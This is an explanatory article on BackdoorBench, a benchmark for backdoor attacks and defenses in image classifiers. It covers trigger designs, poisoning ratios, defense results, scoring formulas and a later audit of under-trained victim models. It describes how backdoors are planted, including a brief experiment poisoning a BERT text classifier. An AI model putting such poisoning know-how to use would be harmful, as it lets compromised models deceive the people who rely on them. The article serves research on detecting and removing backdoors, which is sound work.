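# BackdoorBench: a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defenses in neural networks

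## What is BackdoorBench, and how does it compare attacks with defenses?

BackdoorBench is a public benchmark for backdoor attacks on neural networks and defenses against them. It consists of a codebase, a standard test procedure, an online leaderboard and downloadable trained models. Baoyuan Wu's group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, built it. The paper introducing it, *BackdoorBench* by Wu, Chen and colleagues, appeared in 2022 in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Nearly all of the paper's experiments concern image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

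A backdoor attack makes a model behave normally on ordinary inputs but give the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a small patch, a faint overlay or some other pattern. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, to copies of training photographs of American stop signs and labeled those copies "speed limit". A network trained on the mixture did about as well on ordinary signs as one trained on clean data (89.3% against 90.0% on average), but it classified about 90% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

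Anyone who tests a backdoored network on clean photographs will find nothing wrong with it. This matters because people routinely download datasets and trained models from strangers, or pay an outside company to do the training.

BackdoorBench runs a small version of the same attack. Its BadNets trigger is a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of the picture, and every training image stamped with it is labeled class 0, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The poisoning ratio is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, so a ratio of 10% means 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The victim model is the network this training produces, before any attempt to repair it. In the *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, Wu, Chen and colleagues report a BadNets victim that classifies 91.3% of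 clean test images correctly and assigns 95.0% of stamped ones to the airplane class. At a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, or 50 images, the backdoor barely forms, and the victim assigns only 1.2% of stamped images to that class.

### The problem of incompatible tests

Researchers usually base a defense on an observation about existing backdoors, and soon afterwards someone designs an attack for which the observation no longer holds. Wu and colleagues complained that nobody could tell how much progress the field was making. Papers compared each new method with only a handful of earlier ones, on few models and datasets, and often under different assumptions about what the attacker can do. This was partly because reimplementing another group's method is slow and often fails.

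*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had already described the same problem. For example, nobody knew whether STRIP, a well-known method for detecting triggered inputs, worked against a newer attack called ABE. Two other attacks, TrojanNN and Latent Backdoor, had been tested with triggers of different shape, size and transparency, on different datasets and networks, so their published results were hard to compare. In response, Pang and colleagues built TrojanZoo, an open platform for image classifiers that by early 2022 included 8 attacks and 14 defenses. The first version of BackdoorBench had the same number of attacks and five fewer defenses.

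Wu and colleagues name TrojanZoo as the most similar benchmark and point to two differences. First, TrojanZoo uses an object-oriented style that defines each module as a class, while BackdoorBench builds each method as a chain of functions, which its makers consider easier to follow. This difference is small, and it shrank when the group reorganized its own methods into classes for a later version. Second, TrojanZoo's analysis covers topics such as trigger size and transparency and whether a backdoor survives when someone adapts the model to a new task, while BackdoorBench's covers the poisoning ratio, the number of classes, and how quickly a network learns and forgets poisoned images. Pang and colleagues, who made TrojanZoo, had also objected that most evaluations assume an attacker who never adapts to the defense. The 2022 BackdoorBench grid runs each attack at fixed settings, so it does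 not address this objection.

### Attackers and defenders

BackdoorBench divides attacks into two kinds by what the attacker controls. In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker can change only the training data, for example by slipping altered pictures into a public dataset. In a training-controllable attack, the attacker also controls the training process, as a supplier of finished models would, and can shape the trigger and the network's weights together. Of the eight attacks in the 2022 version, only Input-Aware and WaNet require control of the training process.

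| Attack | Trigger | Labels of poisoned images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | Small opaque patch in a fixed place | Changed to the target class |
| Blended | A whole second picture, laid faintly over the first | Changed |
| LC (label-consistent) | Patch on target-class images that the attacker has made hard to recognize | Left correct |
| SIG | Faint wave pattern across target-class images | Left correct |
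| LF (low frequency) | Smooth disturbance without the sharp edges that give other triggers away | Changed |
| SSBA | Hidden text string, encoded differently in each image | Changed |
| Input-Aware | A separate trigger for each image, produced by a second network | Changed |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the whole image | Changed |

The third column matters because a person who looks through a BadNets training set will find pictures of dogs labeled "airplane". Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, designed LC to avoid this. They poisoned only correctly labeled images and distorted them so that the usual features were hard to learn from and the trigger became the easiest clue to the class. Blended makes the trigger harder to notice. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, got a success rate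 above 97% with a random pattern and only 115 poisoned images. BackdoorBench uses a picture of Hello Kitty as the trigger, mixed in at 20%.

A defender can act at several points. Before training, the defender can look for poisoned images and throw them out, or cover up the suspected trigger. During training, the aim is to end up with a sound model in spite of poisoned data. After training, the defender has a suspect model, usually with a small set of clean images, and tries to detect the backdoor or remove it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in the extended *BackdoorBench* paper, added a fourth point, inference, when the model is already in use and the defender can reject a suspicious input or recover the right answer for it. The nine defenses of 2022 all belong to the during-training and after-training groups. Six of them come up repeatedly in the results:

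| Defense | When it acts | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning (FT) | After training | Trains the victim model further on clean images |
| Fine-pruning (FP) | After training | Removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes |
| Neural attention distillation (NAD) | After training | Fine-tunes one copy as a "teacher", then trains the victim to match the teacher's internal attention patterns |
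| Neural Cleanse (NC) | After training | Searches for a small pattern that sends images of every class to one target; repairs the model only if the search succeeds |
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | After training | Removes the neurons whose weights are most sensitive to small hostile changes |
| Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) | During training | Sets aside the images that the network learns fastest, then trains the network to unlearn them |

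The remaining three defenses work from the poisoned dataset. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned images by the traces they leave inside a trained network, then retrain without them. Decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD) first trains most of the network without labels, so that it cannot learn to link the trigger to the target class from the false labels.

Wu and colleagues chose methods by two criteria. First, a method had to be either a classic or a recent publication from a leading machine-learning or security venue, so that comparing old and new methods would show the field's progress. Second, it had to be easy to implement and reproduce. This excludes methods that combine several steps and rely on third-party algorithms or rules of thumb, because they have many settings to choose. In 2024, Wu and colleagues added methods whose results vary between runs with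 identical settings to these exclusions.

Choosing methods that are reproducible makes sense for a shared codebase, but it biases the sample. Real attackers have no reason to prefer attacks that others can reproduce, so a defense that beats all eight attacks may still fail against less reproducible ones. The criterion also didn't exclude every unstable method. When some evaluations were repeated with five random seeds, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in some runs and missed it in others, which caused its final scores to vary.

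### One run from start to finish

For example, in a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the input module supplies the clean images and an untrained PreAct-ResNet18, a fairly small image network that is the benchmark's usual test case. A short script draws the white square, and the attack module stamps it onto the chosen share of training images and changes their labels. The network then trains on the resulting dataset for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The program saves the trained network, called the victim model, in one folder with the poisoned training images and a set of triggered test images.

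The user runs the defense as a separate program and gives it the name of that folder. The usage example in the group's code repository, SCLBD's *BackdoorBench*, runs ABL, which trains its own model on the poisoned training images. Fine-tuning would instead take the victim model from the folder, along with a clean sample equal to 5% of the training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10). The evaluation module then tests the repaired model on clean and triggered test images. Users can also run an attack alone, a defense alone, or both together. The 2022 version has five analysis tools that can help explain why a defense failed, including maps of the pixels that drove a prediction.

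The saved folder makes the comparison fair. Two defenses against BadNets at a 10% poisoning ratio start from the same poisoned images and the same victim model, so a difference in their scores cannot come from one being tested on a weaker attack. The group also publishes these files, so anyone can test a new defense on the same victim models without retraining them.

Each method keeps the same settings in every test. Wu and colleagues used the values recommended by a method's inventors where these existed. Otherwise, they searched for values that roughly reproduced the published results in one experimental setup, then kept those values fixed. They chose not to tune each method afresh for every test because doing so would require an enormous amount of computation and the results would be of little use in practice, where a defender has no reliable rule for picking the best values. They count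 sensitivity to settings as part of a method's performance, but acknowledge that some methods may perform below their best with fixed settings.

### The five scores

The 2022 paper uses three measures:

- **Clean accuracy (C-Acc)** is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.
- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class.
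- **Robust accuracy (R-Acc)** is the share of triggered test inputs that the model still assigns to their true class.

An attacker wants high C-Acc and ASR, while a defender wants high C-Acc, low ASR and high R-Acc. ASR and R-Acc can't add up to more than 100%, but they can add up to much less, because the model may classify a triggered picture of a dog as "cat" rather than as "dog" or the attacker's target, "airplane". The defense has then broken the attacker's control without restoring the right answer, and ASR alone doesn't show this.

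The 2024 version adds two measures that each combine a gain with its cost. The defense effectiveness rating (DER) comes from another paper by members of the group, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. The 2024 paper calls it a "rate". The robust improvement rate (RIR) was new. With every share written as a number between 0 and 1:

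DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in C-Acc) + 1] / 2

RIR = [max(0, rise in R-Acc) − max(0, fall in C-Acc) + 1] / 2

Each fall or rise is the change from the victim model to the defended model. The "max(0, …)" function replaces any negative number with zero, and adding 1 and halving puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A defense lowers C-Acc from 91% to 89% and ASR from 95% to 5%, and it raises R-Acc from 4% to 85%. The fall in ASR is 0.90, the fall in C-Acc 0.02 and the rise in R-Acc 0.81, which gives

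DER = (0.90 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.94

RIR = (0.81 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.895

RIR is lower because it gives no credit for triggered images that the model puts in a wrong class other than the attacker's, while DER gives full credit for them. The share of triggered images classified this way rose from 1% before the defense to 10% after it.

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5 on both measures, because every change is zero and the remaining 1 is halved. A defense with a DER of 0.55 is therefore nearly useless, even though a perfect score is 1. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse did not change the model backdoored by the LF attack, so the ASR stayed at 99.06% and the DER was 0.50. Scores can also fall below 0.5. Activation clustering barely weakened the same attack and cut clean accuracy from 93% to 52%, for a DER of 0.32.

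DER counts a gain in clean accuracy as zero. Against one attack that leaves labels correct, fine-tuning raised C-Acc from 84.55% to 90.38% and cut ASR from 99.93% to 10.76%. Its DER was 0.946, but would have been 0.975 if the formula had included the accuracy gain. Zhu and colleagues justify leaving out such gains by saying they rarely occur, although six of the nine defenses in their table raised the accuracy of the model in this example. DER also ignores increases in ASR, so a defense that raises ASR slightly still gets 0.5 if accuracy does not fall.

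The best possible DER also depends on the attack's initial strength. If a victim's ASR is only 74%, a flawless defense scores 0.87, but if the ASR is 99%, the same score is well below the maximum. DER therefore works well for ranking defenses against one victim, but less well for comparing scores across victims.

### How the total reaches 8,000

The 2022 paper advertises 8,000 evaluations. Each of the 8 attacks runs against 9 defenses and once with no defense, which makes 80 combinations. The group planned these at 5 poisoning ratios (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%), on 4 datasets and with 5 network architectures:

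8 × (9 + 1) × 5 × 4 × 5 = 8,000

The datasets are CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100), the German traffic-sign collection GTSRB (43) and Tiny ImageNet (200). The architectures are PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large and DenseNet-161. Since 800 of the runs have no defense, at most 7,200 test an attack against a defense.

The benchmark has fewer usable results than planned. Wu and colleagues give no figures for ANP and DBD on VGG-19, because ANP does not suit the variant of that network they chose and DBD trained unstably on it. These gaps alone account for 320 missing results. LC and SIG also cannot reach poisoning ratios of 5% or 10% on CIFAR-100, because they poison only images that already belong to the target class, and each class makes up 1% of the training data.

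## How well did defenses hold up in BackdoorBench's own tests?

BackdoorBench's two rounds of tests, published in 2022 and 2024, covered image classifiers of the time. Wu and colleagues published a journal version of the second round in August 2025. The main test case in both rounds was the PreAct-ResNet18 network with 5% of its training images poisoned.

Wu and colleagues concluded in 2022 that most defenses could weaken the backdoor in this case without much harm to clean accuracy. Later in the paper, they compared network architectures on CIFAR-10, again at a 5% poisoning ratio, and found that most defenses other than ANP failed to remove backdoors from PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19.

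Both statements can be true because weakening a backdoor is much easier than removing it. Fine-tuning, for example, lowered the ASR of all eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, but left six of them above 87%. The table below covers all nine defenses in this setting, using the full results in Wu and colleagues' supplement. An attack counts as beaten if the defense brought its ASR below 20%. Before any defense, the eight backdoored models had a C-Acc of 92–94% and an ASR of 86–100%.

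| Defense | Attacks beaten (of 8) | C-Acc after defense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 91–93% |
| Fine-pruning | 1 | 92–93% |
| NAD | 1 | 91–93% |
| Neural Cleanse | 3 | 90–94% |
| Activation clustering | 0 | 88–92% |
| Spectral signatures | 0 | 91–93% |
| ANP | 8 | 84–92% |
| ABL | 4 | 46–84% |
| DBD | 6 | 72–88% |

The first six defenses never lowered clean accuracy by more than five points, but they beat an attack in only 6 of 48 tests. A defense can easily preserve a model's accuracy if it hardly changes the model. Neural Cleanse left five of the eight backdoored models almost unchanged and cut the attack success rate below 4% in the other three. ANP, ABL and DBD beat an attack in 18 of 24 tests, but ANP lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points on average, and the models ABL produced classified only 68% of clean images correctly on average.

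The exception for ANP applies only to PreAct-ResNet18, since the benchmark has no ANP results on VGG-19. Neural Cleanse did best on VGG-19, bringing the success rates of five attacks below 10%. It missed LC and SIG, and WaNet had not formed a working backdoor even before any defense was applied.

### Restoring the right answer

On PreAct-ResNet18 at 5% poisoning, Wu and colleagues found that when defended models no longer assigned triggered CIFAR-10 and GTSRB images to the attacker's class, they classified most of them correctly. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, they assigned many to another wrong class. In 2024, Wu and colleagues ranked the four datasets by how often this happened, and the order matched the number of classes: CIFAR-10 (10), GTSRB (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). Their explanation is that the right class is harder to recover when there are more candidates.

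Part of the shortfall arises because the network makes mistakes even without an attack. When trained on clean data, PreAct-ResNet18 classifies only 57% of Tiny ImageNet's test images correctly, so even a perfect defense would leave about 43% of triggered images misclassified. This can't explain the whole ranking, though, because the shortfall is larger on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, even though the network is more accurate on GTSRB (98% versus 94%).

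The trigger can also make the object itself hard to recognize. On CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning ratio, ANP cut SIG's ASR to 0.2%, but the repaired model put only 50% of the triggered images in their true class. The evidence is clearer for LC, which produces no working backdoor at a 0.1% ratio (its ASR is 4.7%). The network still classifies only 67% of images with the LC trigger correctly, against 94% of clean ones. Even a defense that removes the backdoor completely probably wouldn't do much better.

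### Easy and hard attacks

In the 2024 round, Wu and colleagues tested 16 defenses against 12 attacks and compared them by defense effectiveness rating (DER), which is 0.5 for a defense with no effect. On PreAct-ResNet18 with 5% of the training data poisoned, most defenses scored high against BadNets. Most scored low against Blended on all four datasets, although that attack dates from 2017.

In the 2022 CIFAR-10 results, the Blended attack's ASR stayed above 98% under seven of the nine defenses. ANP cut it to 12%. ABL cut it to zero, but clean accuracy fell from 94% to 66%. The DER formula gives ANP 0.91 and ABL 0.86, so a defense can lower accuracy by 28 points and still score well.

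DER also dropped for most defenses on Tiny ImageNet. DER doesn't take the true class into account, so this is a separate problem from restoring the right answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test defenses on larger datasets. Tiny ImageNet has both more classes and more training images than the other three datasets, so their comparison doesn't identify the cause of the drop. In the 2022 round, however, they found ABL very effective against all the attacks on Tiny ImageNet, again with PreAct-ResNet18 and a 5% poisoning ratio.

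### Why more poison can make an attack easier to defeat

Without a defense, poisoning more images generally produces a stronger backdoor, but after some defenses it can leave a weaker one. For example, when a PreAct-ResNet18 attacked with LC on CIFAR-10 is fine-tuned, the ASR rises from 4% at a poisoning ratio of 0.1% to 11% at 0.5%, 87% at 1% and 96% at 5%, then falls to 11% at 10%.

The next table gives the ASR of each attack at 5% and then at 10% poisoning, for the same dataset and network.

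| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | ABL | Activation clustering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 89% → 95% | 4% → 1% | 0% → 0% | 76% → 86% |
| Blended | 100% → 100% | 99% → 96% | 0% → 1% | 99% → 100% |
| LC | 100% → 100% | 96% → 11% | 99% → 0% | 97% → 99% |
| SIG | 97% → 98% | 96% → 2% | 0% → 0% | 93% → 95% |
| LF | 98% → 99% | 94% → 78% | 98% → 0% | 95% → 98% |
| SSBA | 95% → 98% | 87% → 75% | 0% → 0% | 93% → 96% |
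| Input-Aware | 90% → 98% | 89% → 2% | 93% → 90% | 92% → 89% |
| WaNet | 86% → 90% | 31% → 17% | 95% → 0% | 89% → 97% |

Wu and colleagues' general explanation is that heavier poisoning makes poisoned and clean images easier to tell apart, and many defenses depend on that difference. They examined three defenses in detail.

The evidence is most direct for ABL, which unlearns the 1% of training images with the lowest loss early in training, or 500 images for CIFAR-10. Loss measures how wrong the network is about an image. Against LC at 5% poisoning, all 500 were clean, so unlearning them cut clean accuracy from 93% to 76% and left ASR at 99%. At 10% poisoning, all 500 were poisoned, and ASR fell to zero. Wu and colleagues also measured a wider gap in loss between poisoned and clean images at the higher ratio, which fits this result.

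ABL has the reverse problem when very few images are poisoned. At a ratio of 0.1%, only 50 CIFAR-10 images carry the trigger, so at least 450 of the 500 that ABL sets aside must be clean. When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests with five random seeds, the images ABL selected at low ratios varied widely between runs, and so did the resulting ASR. The overall pattern across poisoning ratios stayed the same.

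Fine-tuning changes a network's weights mainly in response to mistakes on the clean tuning images. In the LC test, the network trained with 5% poisoning already classified 99% of those images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct and the backdoor survived. At 10% poisoning, the network classified 92% correctly, and its neurons' responses to triggered images changed much more during fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues infer that a heavily poisoned network fits clean data less well, so fine-tuning changes it more. Results for fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse, which also involve fine-tuning, follow a similar curve.

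However, LC is an unusual case to base this explanation on. Because it poisons only target-class images, a ratio of 10% on CIFAR-10 alters every airplane image in the training set, leaving the victim no clean ones to learn from. The victim's clean accuracy fell from 93% at 5% poisoning to 85% at 10%. SIG has the same limitation and lost about as much accuracy. The other six victims lost at most 1.3 points, and fine-tuning improved much less against most of them. The exception is Input-Aware, whose victim's clean accuracy barely moved, from 91.5% to 90.7%, while ASR after fine-tuning fell from 89% to 2%. A poorer fit to clean data may explain the LC and SIG results well, but it probably isn't the only cause.

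ANP prunes neurons past a fixed sensitivity threshold, so the number it prunes can vary. Against SIG, it pruned 328 neurons at 5% poisoning and 466 at 10%, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this extra pruning is why ASR can fall at the higher ratio. In their printed results, though, ANP had already cut SIG's ASR to 0.2% at 5% poisoning, leaving almost no room for a further drop. ANP did worst at lower ratios, where SIG kept an ASR of 24% at 1% poisoning and Blended kept 54% at 0.5%.

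Several defenses do not follow this pattern. In 2022, the exceptions were activation clustering and spectral signatures, for which more poison usually meant a higher ASR. In 2024, Wu and colleagues added DBD, D-BR, D-ST and CLP to the list. All of these except CLP try to filter out poisoned images, and the suggested reason is that they miss more when there are more to find. DBD, for example, held SSBA's ASR to 11% at 5% poisoning but let it reach 99.5% at 10%. CLP prunes neurons without using any data, and Wu and colleagues think that heavier poisoning spreads the backdoor over more neurons than CLP can safely remove. Two other pruning methods, EP and BNP, gave mixed results.

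The pattern also depends on the network. When the poisoning ratio rose from 5% to 10% on CIFAR-10, the ASR of BadNets after NAD fell from 75% to 38% on VGG-19 but rose from 18% to 69% on DenseNet-161. Testing a defense at one ratio on one network can therefore be very misleading.

### Different networks

The effect of architecture was clearest with fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, fine-tuning left SIG with an attack success rate (ASR) of 96% on PreAct-ResNet18 but only 9% on MobileNetV3-Large. Seven attacks had formed a strong backdoor in MobileNetV3-Large, and fine-tuning reduced the ASR of each to below 24%, typically lowering clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points. ANP stopped every attack on PreAct-ResNet18 but had no effect against SIG on EfficientNet-B3, where ASR stayed at 99%.

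BadNets, LC, SSBA and WaNet also failed on EfficientNet-B3 even without a defense, each with an ASR of 10% or less. The network may have learned the triggers poorly, as it did ordinary objects, so these results don't necessarily mean the architecture is safer. Wu and colleagues trained every network from scratch with a basic recipe, and EfficientNet-B3 reached only 65% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 94% for PreAct-ResNet18.

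In 2024, Wu and colleagues compared PreAct-ResNet18, ConvNeXt-tiny and a version of VGG-19 under five attacks to study how network structure affects attack success. SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack, whose triggers vary from image to image, were generally weakest on VGG-19. The researchers then measured how strongly each layer responds to the trigger. From a set of half clean and half poisoned images, they selected those that activated each neuron most and calculated the share that were poisoned. Each layer's score was the highest share among its neurons. At 1% poisoning, these scores closely tracked the attack success rate (ASR) across the three networks.

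VGG-19 is the only one of the three networks without residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer. Wu and colleagues suggest that these shortcuts may amplify the backdoor, but they call the observation preliminary. The networks differ in many other ways, and nobody tested the same network with and without the shortcuts. The 2022 results also count against the idea. For SSBA on CIFAR-10 at 1% poisoning, ASR was 73% on PreAct-ResNet18 and 11% on VGG-19, but only 10% on MobileNetV3-Large, which has residual connections.

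The 2022 supplement includes a small test of a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Wu and colleagues took a ViT-B/16 model pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. All six attacks reached an ASR above 92%. Fine-tuning brought five of them below 17%, but clean accuracy fell to between 33% and 45%. Neural Cleanse did similar damage to accuracy and missed the SIG attack entirely. ABL left five attacks at 86% or more and reduced the BadNets model's accuracy to chance level. Wu and colleagues conclude that defenses designed for older networks may not suit transformers. However, they reused their settings from those older networks, which may partly explain the poor results.

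BackdoorBench's ImageNet test, with 1,000 classes, covers only attacks. On PreAct-ResNet18 with 0.1% of the images poisoned, BadNets reached an attack success rate of 76% and Blended reached 99%. The same ratio was too low for BadNets on CIFAR-10, where it amounts to 50 images, compared with well over 1,000 on ImageNet.

The supplement also includes one experiment on text. Wu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data for BERT, a language model used as a text classifier, and applied ONION, a defense that deletes words that look out of place. The two attacks hide the trigger in word choice or sentence structure, so there are no odd words to delete. The attack success rate stayed above 88% in five of six tests.

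### Sensitivity to settings

A defense's score also depends on its hyperparameters, the settings a user chooses before running it. In 2024, Wu and colleagues varied one important setting per defense, using PreAct-ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and the BadNets and Blended attacks at 5% poisoning. The pruning defenses ANP, CLP and EP were the most sensitive, and both ASR and clean accuracy changed sharply with the amount of pruning.

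In the 2022 supplement's results for ANP against BadNets at 10% poisoning, on the same dataset and network, raising the pruning threshold from 0.2 to 0.6 cut ASR from 8% to 0.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 87% to 70%. A real defender would find it hard to choose a threshold, because they don't know the trigger and so can't measure ASR.

ABL was fairly stable in the 2024 test, but that test used only two attacks. In 2022, Wu and colleagues varied ABL's flooding value, a floor on the training loss. Against a version of Input-Aware with a denser trigger than usual, the attack success rate after ABL was 0.3% at a flooding value of 0.1 and 99.8% at 0.5. The benchmark uses 0.5 throughout, so this setting caused at least one of ABL's failures.

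Attacks are also sensitive, mostly to the strength of the trigger. A larger BadNets patch makes the attack stronger but easier to remove. At a threshold of 0.2, ANP cut the attack success rate from 65% to 38% for a single white pixel, and from 98% to 6% for a patch of 5 by 5 pixels.

### How networks learn triggers

ABL assumes that networks learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. In 2022, Wu and colleagues found this pattern for all five attacks they tracked, including BadNets, on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 at 10% poisoning. The loss on triggered test images fell faster and settled at a lower level than the loss on clean test images.

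In 2024, Wu and colleagues tracked the loss on the training images instead, using BadNets, Blended and SIG with the same dataset and network. The network again learned poisoned images faster than clean ones in most cases, especially with more poisoned images or a stronger trigger. BadNets was the exception. The network learned its poisoned images more slowly than clean ones, although the finished backdoor worked well. Wu and colleagues believe that the small patch does not survive data augmentation, the random changes that a training program makes to images. They did not report a run without augmentation to check this, but they say they trained without it in 2022, which might explain why the network learned BadNets images quickly then.

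Wu and colleagues also examined why triggers are easy to learn. Each training image pushes the network's weights in some direction, and the pushes from poisoned images were both larger and more alike than those from clean images. They attribute this similarity to the shared target class. When poisoned images are rare, however, their combined push is weak. The network forgets a poisoned image when it classifies the image as the attacker wanted after one pass through the data but not after the next. At poisoning ratios of 0.1% and 0.5%, it often forgot poisoned images more readily than clean ones. At 5% and 10%, it often forgot them less readily.

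A backdoor can also respond to triggers that the attacker never used in training. In 2022 tests of the Blended attack, a model trained on a faint overlay (10% strength) also reacted to stronger ones (20% or 30%), but a model trained at 30% did not react easily to fainter ones. A model backdoored with SSBA was likely to respond to other hidden strings of the same length. In 2024, Wu and colleagues moved the BadNets patch around the picture. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with the patch in the top left corner could also respond to one in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. This pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100. Backdoors generally responded to a wider range of triggers when the poisoning ratio was higher.

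Some people plant backdoors in their own models as watermarks, so that they can later prove ownership by showing that a secret trigger works. Wu and colleagues point out that this proof is weaker if other triggers also work.

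## How far can the scores be trusted?

BackdoorBench scores a defense by comparing the defended model with the victim model it started from, so a poorly trained victim can distort the result. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) audited the benchmark's code, public leaderboard and victim models, and found under-trained victims for three of the benchmark's 16 attacks (WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP). BPP, or BppAttack, was added to the benchmark after 2022 and uses a slight reduction in an image's colors as its trigger.

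### Victims that stop training too soon

The learning rate controls how far a network's weights move at each training step. Training usually starts with a high rate, which lets the network learn quickly, and ends with a low one, which lets it settle. BackdoorBench's default recipe lasts 100 epochs and lowers the rate smoothly, almost to zero.

WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP use a different schedule, which divides the learning rate by ten at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. This schedule comes from the attacks' original code, which trains for 600 or 1,000 epochs. BackdoorBench shortened training to 100 epochs but kept the same drop points, so training ends just as the first drop is due and the rate stays at 0.01 throughout.

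On the public leaderboard, the victim models of these attacks were the three least accurate in 30 of 31 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at poisoning ratios up to 5%. With PreAct-ResNet18, their clean accuracy averaged 2.1 points lower than the other victim models' on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 points lower on CIFAR-100.

Fine-tuning then recovers the lost accuracy. BackdoorBench's version trains the victim for another 100 epochs on clean images, which raises a WaNet victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 90% to about 93%. Much of this improvement has nothing to do with the backdoor, although in the results the defense appears to both remove the backdoor and improve the model.

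To show this, Xu and colleagues trained never-poisoned twins, control models made by the same recipe with almost no poisoned data. BackdoorBench's code doesn't allow a poisoning ratio of zero, so most twins had ten poisoned images out of 50,000, and the researchers used a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. When they bypassed the restriction and used no poisoned images, the results changed by at most 0.35 points. They then ran the same defenses on the twins. The accuracy a twin loses is how much accuracy the defense removes from a model with no backdoor, which they call the tare, after the weight of an empty container.

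Next, they trained WaNet models with the default schedule and BadNets models with WaNet's schedule, changing nothing else, and repeated each version with 11 random seeds. The table shows the average drop in the twins' clean accuracy, in percentage points. Negative values mean accuracy rose.

| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's C-Acc before defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
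| WaNet | Never drops (original) | 91.50% | −1.99 | −1.68 | −1.85 | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Falls smoothly (swapped) | 94.18% | +0.51 | +0.86 | +0.99 | +0.78 |
| BadNets | Falls smoothly (original) | 93.71% | +0.13 | +1.05 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| BadNets | Never drops (swapped) | 91.09% | −2.29 | −1.95 | −2.00 | −2.08 |

In 131 of 132 individual tests, the defenses lowered accuracy when the learning rate had fallen and raised accuracy when it had not. For the models attacked with WaNet, the average gain shrank from 3.07 points to 0.25, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

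The same reversal appeared with BPP, with a VGG-19 network, and in BackdoorBox, a separate toolkit. BackdoorBox normally trains WaNet for 200 epochs and lowers the learning rate at epochs 150 and 180. When Xu and colleagues cut training to 100 epochs without moving those drops, fine-tuning raised the twin's accuracy by 6.1 points. The gain disappeared when they moved the drops to epochs 50 and 75.

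The evidence for Input-Aware is weaker because it has no usable comparison model. Training with ten poisoned images already gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 17–46%, and training with one image failed. However, lowering the learning rate at epochs 30, 60 and 90 raised the victim model's clean accuracy from 91.2% to 93.1%.

### Effects on DER and on published claims

DER doesn't reflect these gains because it counts any rise in clean accuracy as a drop of zero. Xu and colleagues checked five defenses on the public CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 10% poisoning. DER counted a gain as zero in 13 of 15 results for the under-trained victims, but in none of the 25 results for BadNets, Blended, LF, SSBA and TrojanNN.

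Counting accuracy gains would make the problem worse, because a defense against WaNet would get about 0.015 of extra DER for starting from a poor victim model. Xu and colleagues suggest comparing every defended model with one clean model trained by the default recipe, so that the victim's training schedule no longer affects the accuracy term.

They also read 48 defense papers that cite BackdoorBench and found two whose claims of defending without losing clean accuracy depend on the under-trained victims. The first is TSBD, by Lin and colleagues (2024), which resets some of the victim's weights and then fine-tunes it. Lin and colleagues reported an average clean accuracy of 91.70% over eight CIFAR-10 attacks, compared with 91.34% without a defense. Without WaNet and Input-Aware, the defended average is 91.21%, below the undefended 91.46%. When Xu and colleagues ran the released code, accuracy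 rose by 2.90 points on the original WaNet victims but did not rise on WaNet victims trained with the default schedule.

The other is CGD, which a group led by Binyan Xu published in 2025. It uses CLIP, a model that links images with text, to pick out clean training images for fine-tuning. The group credited CGD with raising accuracy by 3.4% for WaNet and 3.6% for Input-Aware. In the audit, CGD raised the accuracy of the original WaNet victims by 3.69 points and that of their never-poisoned twins by 2.43 points, about two-thirds as much. With the default schedule, CGD lowered the twins' accuracy by 0.41 points.

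TSBD and CGD both have other evidence in their favor, so Xu and colleagues don't say that either fails as a defense. They suspect a similar problem in a third paper, on a defense called PDB, but did not retrain its victim models to check. One person classified all 48 papers, without a second reader.

Correcting the schedule would not remove every misleading gain. SIG uses the default schedule, but at 10% poisoning it leaves no clean airplane images in the training set, and the backdoored models reach only 84.6% clean accuracy. Fine-tuning raises that by 6.2 points.

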